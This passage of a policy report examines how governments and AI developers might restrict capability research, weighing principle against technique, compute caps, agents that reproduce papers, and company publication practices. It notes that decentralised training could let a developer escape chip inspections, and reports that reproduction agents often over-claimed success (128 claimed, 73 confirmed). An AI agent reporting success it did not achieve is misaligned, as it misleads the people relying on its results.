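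This approach is attractive for AI research because a government could restrict data for one dangerous ability and leave general training methods open. Restricting data could work for pathogens because the data is expensive to produce and takes expertise to collect. Software flaws and working code are much easier to find online, so the same approach would probably do less to keep a model from learning to carry out cyberattacks. Data levels also don't cover a new method that makes training cheaper on every kind of data.

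## Where a basic principle becomes a usable technique in AI research

Data controls don't cover general training methods, so a government worried about those methods needs another way to decide what to withhold. Most intermediate categories are based on letting scientists publish principles but not techniques. The AEC had settled on roughly that division by 1950, and the biosecurity board tried to apply it to bird flu research when it asked for the conclusions to be published without the methods. In AI, the same division would let a developer explain what it has learned about building models without giving readers anything they could use.

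Whether a developer can do that depends on what counts as a technique, and AI researchers have no agreed definition.

### Four tests

The earlier cases suggest four tests, which officials often ran together:

- Generality of purpose is the range of ends a finding serves. A principle serves many, and a technique serves one or a few.
- Completeness of the recipe depends on what readers still have to work out. A finding is a technique if a competent engineer could put it to use from the paper alone.
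- Resources needed to use a finding include chips, data and staff. It is a technique if many readers could use it with what they already have, and closer to a principle if they would first need a large investment.
- Time from paper to product is short for a technique and long for a principle. The Corson panel used a version of this test. One year is a convenient, if arbitrary, dividing line.

Five well-known findings show how the tests work. The first is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017. A transformer compares every word in a passage with the others directly, while the designs it replaced mostly read words in order. The second is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which the AI company DeepMind published in March 2022. A developer with a fixed computing budget can use them to decide how to split it between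 a larger model and more training text. As the budget grows, model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion.

The third is the recipe for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. The fourth is DiLoCo, a 2023 method for training one model in several distant data centres. Each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange far less data than in ordinary training.

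The last example comes from interpretability, the study of how models work inside. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Later that year a team that included Stanford researchers used tasks based on induction heads to find out what a rival to the transformer lacked, and then built a better version of the rival, called H3.

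The verdicts in the table are this report's own judgements. They benefit from hindsight, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Finding | Generality of purpose | Completeness of the recipe | Resources needed to use it | Time from paper to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Principle: works for text, images and proteins | Technique: full equations and settings | Technique: its authors needed only eight chips | Principle: over two years to Google's search engine |
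| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Principle: apply to language models for any use | Technique: the main rule fits in a sentence | Principle: matter mainly to those who can afford large runs | Technique: developers used them within a year |
| DeepSeek-R1 recipe (2025) | Unclear: works best where a program can check the answer | Technique: detailed method, though no training data | Unclear: cheap on a small model, expensive at full size | Technique: DeepSeek released the product with the paper |
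| Training across distant data centres (2023) | Technique: solves one engineering problem | Technique: the algorithm fits on a page | Principle: the user still needs many chips | Unclear: about a year to a demonstration model |
| Induction heads (2022) | Principle: explain how models use context | Principle: no instructions for a better model | Technique: small experiments are enough | Principle: months to a new design, longer to a product |

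No finding gets the same verdict on all four tests. A rule that restricted findings with at least one "technique" verdict would restrict all five, while a rule that required at least three would restrict none.

The generality test gives the most worrying result. In most fields, a general finding is far from any particular use, so the 1985 directive could protect basic research with little risk. In AI, a general finding may improve every use at once. The transformer counts as a principle under this test, and it has probably done more for AI capabilities than the other four findings combined.

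A reviewer in 2017 might not have seen that the transformer was a general method. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so she could reasonably have called it a technique with a narrow and harmless purpose. She would also have had to guess how long it would take to reach a product.

The verdict on resources depends on whose resources the reviewer considers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Most of that presumably went into the base model, whose weights DeepSeek had already released, so anyone could start from those weights or from a much smaller model. Within days of the R1 paper, graduate students at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect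 in a number game for about $30.

DiLoCo fits this scheme badly. Its main danger may be that it lets someone train a large model without gathering the chips in one place, where inspectors could find them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a treaty might prohibit research on decentralised training for this reason. This argument is about enforcement and would apply equally to a principle or a technique.

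### From a description to working code

The completeness test is hard to use because a clear description of an algorithm is already close to a program. DeepSeek's recipe is a good example. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

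Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A programmer can write this step in a few lines of code.

Even if DeepSeek had withheld the formula and reported only that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning, a specialist would have known what to try and could probably have found something that worked about as well.

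However, papers leave out a good deal of knowledge, which *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides into three kinds. The first is details that authors expect readers to know from related work. The second is a practical feel for whether a training run is going well, which authors can't easily write down. The third is habits that a whole field shares, such as standard ways of preparing data.

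Li and colleagues built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, to recover all three. It looks for the first kind in the code of papers that the target paper cites. It recovers the second by running its own code and fixing what goes wrong, and the third by comparing many similar projects. On 40 recent papers, the agent's code differed in performance from the official code by about 10% on average.

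A team that deletes details from its paper and withholds its code may conceal less than it thinks, because the missing settings may be in the published code of five earlier papers. These omissions would better protect a method with few similar published methods, because an agent trying to reproduce it would have less to borrow from.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Reviewers will often see new methods tested only on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) presents evidence that such tests can badly understate a method's value to a large developer.

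Gundlach and colleagues used a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach a given performance and a new one needs only C ÷ f, the gain is f. They asked whether f grows with C, whereas earlier estimates usually treated it as fixed for each innovation.

In one set of experiments, researchers removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and their effect hardly changed with scale. In another set, the researchers trained transformers of up to about 29 million parameters (learned numbers) and compared them with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder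 one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023. They estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352 at that scale. The Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where the factors add. With a budget of only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be a factor of about 20.

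The large figures deserve caution because they are extrapolated from very small models. They depend on how fast LSTMs improve with size, although the two big changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated gap between the designs is a quarter larger or smaller. More tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The total is also lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same period, and Gundlach and colleagues can't say whether better data, smaller innovations or errors in their trend explain the difference. They did not study progress after 2023, so their results leave out reasoning methods like DeepSeek's.

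The pattern may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that the field may have developed methods that favour large scale because developers were scaling up. If computing power became scarce, researchers might find methods that work well with little of it.

Even so, the result creates a problem for the university team whose method halves the cost of training. If the team measured that saving on a small model, its reviewer can't tell whether the method will save a large developer half its costs, seven-eighths of them or nothing. Scher notes that people in industry report many ideas that work in small experiments but scale poorly. Finding out would require a large test, which the team probably can't afford.

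### How much computing the discoveries took

Large developers gain most from the big innovations, but others can make them too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the amount of compute that researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

He identified 36 innovations in the main training of those models or their direct predecessors. For each, he added up the computation in the experiments reported in the original paper. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware where the paper gave enough information.

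The amount of computation behind each innovation varied widely. The transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which a single H100 could now repeat in about a day. The Chinchilla paper took about 10^23, about 2,600 times as much. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of those nine still required a lot of hardware at once, because testing a way to coordinate hundreds of chips requires hundreds of chips.

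Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on computing. About half would have been possible under a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures understate how much computing discovery took. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and most of the later work that confirmed a method at scale. They also exclude unpublished work by closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the later stages of training, which produced R1's gains. On the other hand, researchers with less computing would have used it more carefully.

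Discoveries that need little computation may also become less typical. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach about 10^24 operations by 2028.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His result supports their view that limits on chips must be combined with limits on research, but it also shows how hard the research limits would be to enforce. Scher, also at the institute, describes a cluster of about eight H100s as small enough to be "effectively undetectable". Inspectors have a better chance of noticing a large test than the small experiments that come before it.

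### Papers that combine, and computing that gets cheaper

A reviewer who judges papers one at a time will also miss what they make possible in combination. DeepSeek published the scoring formula behind R1 almost a year before R1 itself, in a paper on mathematical problem solving, and released R1's base model in December 2024. Neither looked like a way to build a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 combined even more published work. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for it, DeepSeek developed five and took the other twelve from other groups' publications.

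In the *Progressive* case, government lawyers argued that a combination of public information could itself be secret. That approach could work for an article about a bomb, because the government can review the article before it is published. In AI, the combination is often a company's internal training code, which nobody submits for review.

Combining methods has diminishing returns. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the gain over an LSTM was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A reviewer who assumed that all gains multiply would overestimate the danger of each new paper.

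As computing costs fall, more developers can afford to use a technique, even if nobody publishes anything new. According to figures that Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, while the computation a dollar buys rises about 1.3 times. If both trends hold, costs fall by a factor of almost four a year, and a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $2 million in three years. Costs would probably fall more slowly for small developers if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the algorithmic gain appears only at scale.

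One paper can also invalidate officials' judgment of another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3 that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If they are even roughly right, a later paper on efficiency might let many others use a method that officials had considered safe because only the richest companies could afford it.

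A restriction based on resources would therefore need an expiry date or regular review, much as the AEC's declassifications followed changes in what was worth protecting. The AEC mostly had to decide when a secret had become harmless, but AI reviewers would also have to consider whether published papers had become dangerous, when it was too late to withdraw them.

### AI agents as readers

If AI agents can turn papers into working programs, they shorten the step from principle to technique for everyone who has access to them. Several studies from 2026 test this, with mixed results.

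*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test for this purpose. The test used one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. An agent had to reproduce each result within a set computing budget, using the paper and whatever its authors had released. Because agents often claim success too readily, another AI model checked the evidence from each run. The checking model's judgements agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

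The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. For papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27%. For papers without code, it was 15%.

These figures are only a rough guide to how much protection authors get from withholding their code, because each group contained different papers. Authors who don't release code may also write less complete papers, or work on methods that are harder to reproduce. The four agents attempted each paper only once, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models might do considerably better.

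The failures had more to do with judgement than computing power. Failed attempts used less than a third of their budget on average. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A human expert would probably make that mistake less often, and future agents may too.

Attempts are also cheap. The average run cost about $12, and each confirmed success about $66. A rival laboratory could have an agent try every paper from a conference and keep whatever worked, but it would still need to recognise the successes. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the checker confirmed only 73.

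Larger efforts support the same conclusion. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, helped organise a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents on papers from another major conference. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that the agents verified at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers they examined, but fully reproduced only 266, or 12%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

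Other studies report better results for the agents but set easier tests. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) withheld the original code from their agents and still report success in all twelve runs. But they used only four papers, all several years old, and the agent chose which claims to reproduce and what would count as a match.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Faraday, trained to direct a larger coding agent. Each task was to recreate a single figure from a paper in an hour. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks. This result is weak evidence about new methods at full scale, because most of the experiments had to be scaled down, the papers were well known, and the agents had internet access.

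Faraday, a system for turning papers into code, also combines earlier published work. Falck and colleagues started with a model whose weights Alibaba had released, and trained it with a modified form of a scoring method that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had published as a technique for solving mathematics problems.

The newest models write software far better than these reproduction rates might suggest. *Zero2Repo* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole software projects, reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 94% of the hidden tests on each of seventeen tasks. If these models can write almost any well-specified program, the remaining obstacle to reproducing a paper's method is whatever the paper leaves out. Withholding code would then hinder reproduction less than it does now, though withholding details may still hinder it.

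For now, agents seem to shorten the step a lot when authors release code and only somewhat when they don't. Most authors release it. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 687 papers before choosing their hundred, and about three-quarters came with code. A rule asking researchers to keep the code for sensitive papers private would therefore change normal practice and have some effect, at least until agents improve.

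### Safety research that improves models

Many people who want to restrict capability research would exempt safety research, so they need a second line, between capability and safety. As with the line between principle and technique, a finding can easily fall on both sides.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. It also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that companies could sell. Barnett mentions it as an example of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues include constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced to make models harmless, among the methods that "change model utility".

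The history of induction heads is similar, except that other people found the commercial use. Anthropic's researchers wanted to understand transformers, partly so that someone could check what a model was doing. The H3 team wanted a better language model, and they learned from the published explanation what their design was missing. A reviewer in early 2022 would have had little reason to object to Anthropic's paper.

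Capability research can also help safety research. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so safety researchers can inspect that reasoning, although it may not fully match what the model is doing. Agents that reproduce papers could expose false results in both fields. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that an AI system would need the same skill to improve itself by doing its own research.

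A rule could rely on the author's stated purpose, though authors can easily misstate it. If safety papers were exempt from review, companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research. They could often do so without lying, because nearly any improvement in reliability makes a model both safer and more useful.

Alternatively, reviewers could ask whether a finding helps safety more than it helps capability. This is the better question, but it requires two forecasts instead of one, and the forecasts have no common unit. A reviewer of the induction heads research would have had to weigh a better understanding of every existing transformer against a contribution to a rival design that didn't yet exist.

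Mistakes also have different consequences for safety research. Outsiders can't use a safety method that its developer keeps secret, as civilian cipher designers found when IBM withheld differential cryptanalysis. A rule might therefore keep safety papers open by default and let reviewers restrict one only with evidence of a specific and large gain in capability. Some useful capability research would be published as a result, which seems acceptable if safety depends on many developers adopting the same methods.

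### A line that sorts most cases

The best way to defend a line between principle and technique is to concede that it will always be blurred. Patent law draws a similar line between abstract ideas, which cannot be patented, and new applications of them, which can. Examiners and courts apply this distinction all the time, though they have never found a definition that settles every case and have had particular trouble with software. A rule for AI research could likewise give clear instructions for most papers and leave the rest to a competent body.

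Most papers would be easy to judge. A study that applies a known method to hospital scans would be of little use to a rival laboratory, and so would a proof about a simplified network. The 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue appeared over about a decade, in a field that publishes thousands of papers a year.

The body's workload would depend on how many papers remained in doubt. Salunkhe and colleagues started with 3,414 papers from one year of NeurIPS. If 5% of those were doubtful, the body would have to rule on about 170 cases from that conference alone, several times as many as the NSA had reviewed in its cryptography trial, according to early counts. That seems feasible for a body with enough expert staff, but not for a part-time panel like the one that read the bird flu papers.

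The body could also clarify the line over time by publishing its decisions, so that authors could compare a new paper with earlier cases. This would be harder than in patent law, where the invention eventually becomes public, because a useful explanation of why the body withheld a method might reveal much of what the method does.

A more serious objection is that a rule can sort most papers correctly and still fail if a few papers matter far more than all the others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the progress they measured. A rule that sorted 99 out of 100 papers correctly but misclassified the transformer paper would have failed at its main task, and the four tests split two to two on that paper.

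The body might do better to judge a finding once someone has shown that it works at scale, rather than when it first appears. The rule could then use the amount of computation behind the experiments, which authors already know. A threshold of 10^22 operations would have sent 12 of Barnett's 36 innovations to review, including the Chinchilla scaling laws, without anyone having to decide whether they were principles or techniques.

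Authors could try to stay below the threshold by reporting only their smaller experiments, so the rule would have to cover all the runs behind a paper. The rule would also have let the transformer through in 2017. The first paper in Barnett's catalogue to reach the body would have been one from September 2019 on splitting large transformers across many chips. By then the transformer design had been public for more than two years, so the body could have withheld only a way of scaling it up.

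## How AI developers delay, stage and withhold their research

The United States has no such body for AI papers. The companies and institutes that do the research decide what to publish, and several hold papers back for months, publish results without methods, or keep whole lines of work internal. Most of their rules are private, so outsiders learn about them from short policy statements, press reports and a few well-documented releases.

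### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2018 a group of 26 researchers led by Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess a paper's risks before publication to decide how much detail to include, and that some findings be shared only among organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics. The group presented these as options to study, and urged the AI field to learn from fields with more experience of research that others could misuse.

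OpenAI tried something similar a year later with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. On 14 February 2019 it published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, along with the training code and data, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. According to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, OpenAI staged the release to gain time to watch the effects of the smaller models and update the risk assessment.

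By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Research partners at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version released in August. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's software detected about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone. These findings made the final release easier to justify, but they can't establish whether staging prevented misuse or GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

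OpenAI staged the release of the weights but withheld little of the research. Its paper explained how it had collected the training text and described the model's design, which was mostly an enlarged version of one OpenAI had published in 2018. The paper allowed others to build a model of the same size while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a replica in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. In August, about six months after the announcement, two master's students at Brown University released a full-size version, which they said took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

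### Secrecy as the starting point

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, had already gone much further. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. The institute does safety research, but it thought that a better basic understanding of AI might also help others build more capable systems. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without stopping to ask whether they were safe to publish.

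Unlike OpenAI, where someone had to make the case for withholding GPT-2, the institute kept results private unless someone made the case for releasing them. Secrecy by default avoids careless publication but makes the research hard for anyone else to judge. In December 2020 the institute said that the main research effort it had kept private had largely failed. Outsiders had little evidence to check this claim, and other researchers could not learn much from the failure.

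Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a London company that published a policy on sharing information in 2022. Wasil and colleagues report that its staff treat information as secret, private or public. They may share secret information only with specific people and private information only with a broadly defined group, and they learn only what is relevant to their own work. The system resembles government classification but has no clearances or criminal penalties.

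In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended changes to research habits. It asked researchers to report the possible harms of their work and the computing it used, and to discuss such harms as a normal part of research. It asked research managers to look for harms early in a project and commend staff who find them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks. These recommendations give better information to whoever decides whether to publish, but they don't include criteria for withholding a paper.

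### Borrowing from other fields

Wasil and colleagues compared AI publication practices with those in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, and made three proposals. Developers would set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, and would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. Developers would also store findings in private repositories that record the date, much as Szilard's plan would have let physicists establish priority without printing their papers.

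The main argument for this caution is that a developer can release a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Wasil and colleagues add that open publication particularly helps the least careful developers. If nine out of ten groups are cautious, the tenth may be the most likely to build and deploy something dangerous, and it can read the same papers as everyone else.

Delay is harder to reverse than this suggests, because a safety researcher who lacks a method this year can't use it on this year's models. Wasil and colleagues accept that secrecy may keep information from people who could find flaws. They suggest that outsiders will tolerate restrictions more readily if developers share whatever is clearly safe, much as one treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons.

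The review boards that Wasil and colleagues propose would be less independent than most of the bodies they studied. A company's safety team may know the risks well, but its members would have to weigh the interests of their own employer. Wasil and colleagues say outside organisations or governments could run the same procedures, and they admit that developers could game all three proposals. For example, a company could write a questionnaire that its own papers always pass.

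### The embargo at Google DeepMind

The *Financial Times* reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication, citing seven of the company's current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises their accounts. Researchers have to wait six months before releasing content that the company considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. They also need several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

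DeepMind's managers block some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these include papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and papers that compare Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. Some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems also stayed unpublished, because DeepMind did not want to appear hostile.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research and remains committed to doing so while balancing its competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. These details all come from one newspaper's interviews and don't include a count of delayed or blocked papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules affect a few papers a year or most of the important ones.

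If the team whose method halves the cost of training worked at DeepMind, its managers would presumably consider the paper strategic. Google could use the method immediately, while everyone else waited for publication. A rival that can afford four training runs a year without the method and eight with it would do two fewer during a six-month embargo, unless it found the method independently or hired someone who knew it.

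A six-month embargo is short compared with the more than two years that the transformer took to reach Google's search engine. But Xataka On reports that one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. If the researcher is right, DeepMind might block its most important results and outsiders would never see them, while the embargo would apply mainly to work of middling value.

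Some people also left DeepMind directly because of the restrictions, ITdaily reports, and one researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer". Szilard foresaw this problem in 1940, when he suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their papers. If strict publication rules drive researchers away, those researchers may spread the insights the rules were meant to protect.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Science could lose a great deal if projects like this were withheld, but AlphaFold may not be typical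 of what DeepMind now withholds, because the reported restrictions affect generative AI most, where Google competes directly with OpenAI.

### Other companies' choices

In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, cited by Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said that it rarely publishes capability research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It does publish safety research, such as its work on induction heads, so the policy depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult. Anthropic gave no detailed test for this in the statement.

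When OpenAI released a report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, although he expected safety to become more important.

DeepSeek, by contrast, has published its methods in detail and released the weights of its main models. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that publishing helps to attract talented staff. These are commercial reasons for openness, and a company in DeepSeek's position may have more to gain from it than Google does.

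DeepSeek's choice to publish also makes secrecy at other companies less effective, because DeepMind's embargo on a method is of little use once DeepSeek finds and publishes the same method.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a rough measure of disclosure across the industry. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. New questions and newly added companies probably explain part of the fall. The index also covers many topics besides research methods, such as the sources of training data and a model's effects after release. DeepSeek scored below the average despite its detailed papers, so a low score is weak evidence that a company withholds capability research.

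### Telling safety from commerce

A company may withhold a training method because it fears misuse or because it fears competition. Outsiders need evidence of the motive because it helps predict what the company will do next. A company protecting its commercial interests is likely to publish the method once doing so becomes profitable, even if the method is still dangerous, and it will also withhold harmless information that is embarrassing.

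The choice of papers is some evidence of DeepMind's motive. If it blocked papers showing that Gemini performs worse than a competitor, as its former researchers told the *Financial Times*, safety can't be the reason, because such results don't give anyone a dangerous ability. A paper on flaws in OpenAI's models is more ambiguous because criminals might exploit the flaws. But a company worried about that would usually tell OpenAI privately and publish after a fix, as happened with the software tested in the DNA screening paper.

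Who receives the withheld material can also indicate why a developer withheld it. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a highly lethal nerve toxin in 2012. They left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. A developer with a similar motive would give a dangerous finding to people working on defences, possibly including staff at rival companies. A developer that shares the finding only with its own product teams is at least partly protecting a lead.

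The length of a delay can also suggest the reason for it. A safety embargo would normally last until a particular danger had passed, for instance until other developers had fixed a weakness. A standard six-month delay better fits the aim of protecting a competitive lead, though a company might also choose it for simplicity.

The most convincing evidence of a company's stated motive would be a decision that cost it money. Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The delay probably lost Anthropic an early commercial advantage, which supports its stated motive. But that decision concerned a model, and Anthropic now sells its models in a competitive market. Withholding a training method costs a company much less, because it also keeps the method from competitors.

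Selling a model can also speed up progress, even without a paper. Wasil and colleagues think that the release of ChatGPT increased excitement about AI and the pace of its development. Anthropic's reason for not publishing is coherent, but it covers only one of the ways a company can accelerate the field. Outsiders could judge the reason better if Anthropic kept a dated record of each publication decision and let an independent reader examine it.

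On the present evidence, DeepMind's reported restrictions look mostly commercial. Anthropic's policy fits either motive, and it may well serve both.

### 722 manuscripts without the model

OpenAI has also published part of its work by releasing a model's results before the model itself. One example is *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of solutions from an internal version of its next major model. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted on 1 August 2026 that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones. Some mathematicians complained that they could not verify claims without proofs, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

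OpenAI posted the proofs on 6 October, as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI this time disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems, which is not a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one group can contain several results.

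Mathematics suits partial publication unusually well because a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. OpenAI also supplied versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean versions covered about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

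Claims about the model itself are harder to check. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning and says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, the model's name or the computing used for each problem.

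A rival therefore learns that such a model is possible and roughly what it costs to run, but very little about how to train one. For capability research, this is close to the version of the hypothetical training paper that discloses the least, except that outsiders could not check the claimed saving as they can check a proof.

OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but in October it gave no date and did not explain what had to happen first. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes a *TIME* article on how developers have increasingly restricted their strongest models because of cyber and biological risks. Such risks may also explain OpenAI's delay, but its announcement does not mention them.

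Outside advisers had some influence on the release. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no decision-making power at any company. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members signed nothing that limits their public statements or choice of advisers.

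AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematics and received more than 600 replies. Its advice included publishing promptly and disclosing the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The group feared a two-tier system in which AI companies would get ahead of everyone else in mathematics.

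OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published the attempt count and the average computing cost but withheld the prompts, and it said that continuing to test its internal models on mathematics was important. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole release two days later. The association accused OpenAI of overlooking the advisers' central point, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI could ignore the advisers' request to disclose more, just as cryptographers could ignore the NSA reviewers' requests to disclose less.

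### What private control lacks

Companies can enforce their rules better than most earlier schemes could. Wasil and colleagues report that Google makes all employees sign non-disclosure agreements and has fired some for leaks. The NSA, in contrast, depended on academics to send in their papers. But companies offer authors and readers fewer protections than either the NSA's plan or the managed access scheme that IBBIS runs for the DNA screening paper.

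| Arrangement | Stated criteria | Appeal | End date | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of cryptography papers | The NSA was to announce the subjects that interested it | To a committee of five, whose advice did not bind anyone | Author could publish at any time | Yes, by the NSA |
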